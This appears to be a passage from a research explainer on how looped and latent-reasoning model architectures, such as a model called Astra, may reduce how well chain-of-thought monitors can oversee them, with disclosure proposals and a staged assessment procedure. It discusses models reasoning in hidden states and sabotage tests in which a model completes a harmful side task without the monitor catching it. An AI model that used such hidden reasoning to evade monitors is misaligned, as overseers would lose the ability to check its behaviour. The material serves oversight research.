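A model that runs 32 layers twice can do as many operations in sequence before writing a token as a model that runs 64 layers once. Some researchers therefore see no reason why the looped model should be harder to monitor. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the argument with a four-layer model that loops through layers 2 and 3 three times, for a total of eight layer passes. On this view, it poses the same risk as an ordinary eight-layer model, and developers have been adding ordinary layers for years without much objection.

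Models of equal depth can still differ in hidden ability. Schwethelm and colleagues found that a looped model predicts text less well than an ordinary model of the same depth, because it has fewer weights. But Kohli and colleagues found that looped models follow more hops in chains of made-up facts than ordinary models of equal depth. Neither group measured how well a monitor could read the models' reasoning. A direct test would be to train a looped and an ordinary model of equal depth on the same data, then compare how often the same monitor catches the same misbehaviour in each.

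The main objection is that a looped model's depth may change. If a model has 20 layers that run once and a block of 50 that loops, it runs 120 layers with two loops and 520 with ten. To deepen an ordinary 120-layer model, a developer has to add layers and train them, and the extra depth slows every later training step. The developer of a looped model could do most of the training with few loops, raise the number near the end, and train only briefly at the higher setting.

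One reply is that more loops don't necessarily help. Logan's model trained with four iterations got worse when run with 16, and Kohli and colleagues' models gained from extra iterations only if they had been trained with more than four. Raschka reports a similar result for Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model that runs 22 layers twice. Its developers found that more passes brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable.

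Cost also limits looping. As Astral Codex Ten points out, the more compute a model uses on each token, the fewer tokens it can write within a fixed budget. Beyond some point, written reasoning is a better use of that compute. That point depends on prices and on the task, and a developer might accept a high cost for a few valuable problems.

These replies make a sudden jump to hundreds of loops less likely but don't rule it out, because most of the evidence comes from small models, and extra loops that fail at first might become useful after a little training. An assessor can check for the latter by briefly training a copy of the model at higher loop counts and testing it again.

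Some critics worry more about the precedent Astra sets than about Astra itself. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt called the change possibly "the single worst development for AI security/safety", provided the news report was accurate. Several experts told Kahn they feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further. Measurements of Astra can't show whether they will, but regular reports on many models would at least show whether depth was rising across the industry.

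### Proposals for disclosure

The most detailed proposal is Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), which appeared a week after Astra's release. Under it, companies would report the approximate distribution of opaque serial depth across their near-frontier models, including the greatest depth among models in significant use. A model counts as near-frontier if it is general-purpose and at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. The proposal covers research prototypes that a company never plans to release, partly because an unsuitable architecture is easier to abandon early.

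A company that wants to keep its architecture secret can report depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's, using the same method for both. For example, if it reported 2.5 times the depth of Gemma 3 1B, anyone could convert that to an NLS depth of about 4,900, using the bound of 1,954 that Sheffield and colleagues calculated. Outsiders can't do this with Pachocki's comparison to GPT-4, because GPT-4's depth is secret.

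Redwood Research also wants independent verification, but doesn't think the verifier always needs to see the architecture. Interviews with employees might be enough if staff also had a way to report false claims to the verifier, but only if they could speak freely. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, around the start of October OpenAI dismissed three safety employees who had raised concerns about the legibility of its models. Two said the reasons they were given concerned their contact with outside safety organizations. OpenAI said all three had mishandled sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. Whoever is right, a company that relied on interviews would need to agree in advance what its staff could tell the verifier.

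Companies could also, or instead, report how fast ability without CoT is growing. Redwood Research suggests comparing this growth with growth in overall ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Suppose earlier models gained 5 points without CoT for every 10 points overall. A new architecture that added 9 points without CoT and 10 overall would then stand out, even if nobody outside the company knew how it worked. The comparison depends on accurate no-CoT scores, so Redwood Research wants developers to train models substantially on similar tasks before testing them.

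The proposal also includes direct tests of monitoring. In one type, testers give the model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, then measure how often it completes the side task without a monitor catching it. They repeat this with different amounts of prompting and training to get a range of results. Outside experts would see the unredacted data, run their own experiments and publish their findings. This would happen about every six months, and possibly whenever a new technique greatly increased depth.

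Finally, companies would publish a policy on which architectures they consider risky and what evidence would persuade them that such an architecture could still be monitored. Sheffield and colleagues also suggest that companies disclose whether they trained a model on the outputs of a much deeper one. The shallower model might pick up abilities that it would not have learned by itself, and this would not show in its depth figure.

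The UK AI Security Institute had raised the issue of architecture in May, before the news about Astra. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts and identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. UK AISI warns in its summary of the findings that architectures that reason in hidden states "would severely weaken current monitoring if they emerged", though the experts disagreed about whether such architectures would become dominant. UK AISI adds that some losses could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers track and report changes in these properties.

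They also note that if future systems store memories as lists of numbers rather than text, a depth figure for a single response would no longer be enough.

Another approach is to publish only the results of monitoring tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers create standard tests of monitorability and report the scores in model cards, the documents that accompany a release. These tests are a more direct measure than depth of what overseers care about. But one participant in the online discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese and/or training against CoTs?* argues that relying on these tests alone would make models seem safer than they are, and asks whether companies could commit to limits on both architecture and measured monitorability. Using both depth bounds and behavioural tests seems sensible because they have different weaknesses.

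### An order of work for assessors

The following procedure combines ideas from the sources, none of which proposes it as a whole. The most similar published proposal is the safety case in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*. It requires showing first that a model lacks dangerous capabilities without its CoT, and then that monitors can detect any that the CoT makes possible. The procedure here helps only with the first part.

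**1. The assessor should calculate the depth bound.** This requires the architecture, the maximum loop count or number of latent thoughts, and the cache rules, but not the weights. The assessor should first establish whether hidden results can pass from one token to the next without going through text. If they can, the bound has to cover the longest permitted response as well as a single token. The assessor should repeat the calculation whenever the operator changes the settings.

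**2. Varying the loop count.** The assessor runs a broad set of tasks at loop counts from one to well above the default to find the highest count that still improves performance on any relevant task. At each count, the assessor records accuracy and how much the hidden states still change. The assessor needs control of the loop count, which the developer could provide through a restricted interface without handing over the weights. A short period of training at higher counts should follow, because without it the tests may understate what the extra loops could do.

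**3. Problems with different numbers of steps.** At the most informative loop counts, the assessor tests the model without CoT on problems that vary in the number of dependent steps, and on a parallel control task. The result is the longest chain the model can solve at each loop count. For a continuous-thought model, the assessor leaves the latent thoughts on and varies their number.

**4. Interventions on the hidden states.** The assessor can run causal tests on problems that the model solves reliably. Each test replaces an intermediate result with one from another problem and checks whether the next result and the answer both change to match. The replacement may have to stay in place for several iterations and cover every copy of the result. The assessor needs the weights or an interface for reading and changing hidden states. Taylor and colleagues consider methods that examine a model's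 internals promising but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere, so a failed intervention shouldn't count as proof that the model does no hidden reasoning.

**5. Report a range and its assumptions.** Suppose a model has Huginn's layout and a limit of 32 iterations. With invented results, a report might say:

- **Demonstrated:** The model uses at least four dependent steps on some problems, according to causal interventions.
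- **Solved without writing:** It answers 12-step problems with at least 80% accuracy, possibly by combining steps.
- **Allowed by the architecture:** It can run up to 132 layers in sequence per token, for an NLS depth of about 10,700.

The figures of four and 12 are numbers of steps in a particular kind of problem, while 132 is a number of layers, so averaging them or treating the difference as unused reasoning ability would be misleading. The report should also state how much training the model received before the tests and which loop counts the assessor tried. It should add that the depth figure of 132 holds only while each iteration keeps separate cache entries.

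Each stage builds on the one before it. The design determines which settings to test, and the step tests should use the loop counts that help most. Those tests identify problems the model solves often enough for interventions to be informative. An assessor who started with interventions could easily spend weeks on an iteration or problem where the model does nothing useful.

### What outsiders can't determine

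Most outside researchers can use a closed model only by sending it text and reading the text it returns. This access is enough for some of the third stage, but not for the other stages.

| Question | Access needed | Possible with text access alone? |
|---|---|---|
| How much depth does the design allow? | Architecture, cache rules and maximum loop count | No |
| Would more loops improve the model? | Control of the loop count, ideally with some training | No |
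| How long a chain can it solve without CoT? | A way to stop it from writing any reasoning | Only at the settings the operator provides |
| Does it use dependent hidden steps? | Weights, or access to change hidden states | No |
| Did looping make it harder to monitor? | Comparable models with and without looping | No |

The published estimate of Astra's no-CoT time horizon, roughly 15 to 40 minutes, comes from tests at a single unknown loop count. It shows that Astra can do more without writing out its reasoning than earlier models could, but not whether looping is the reason. If OpenAI raised the loop count, outsiders would have to repeat the tests to notice any change, and they still couldn't tell whether the loop count or new training had caused it.

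Open weights solve many of these problems, since anyone can inspect the architecture, change the loop count and edit the hidden states. But they don't show how a particular company runs the model, including its maximum loop count and cache settings. The last question in the table is even harder to answer, because it requires at least two models that differ only in whether they loop, and at Astra's scale very few organizations besides OpenAI could afford to train them.
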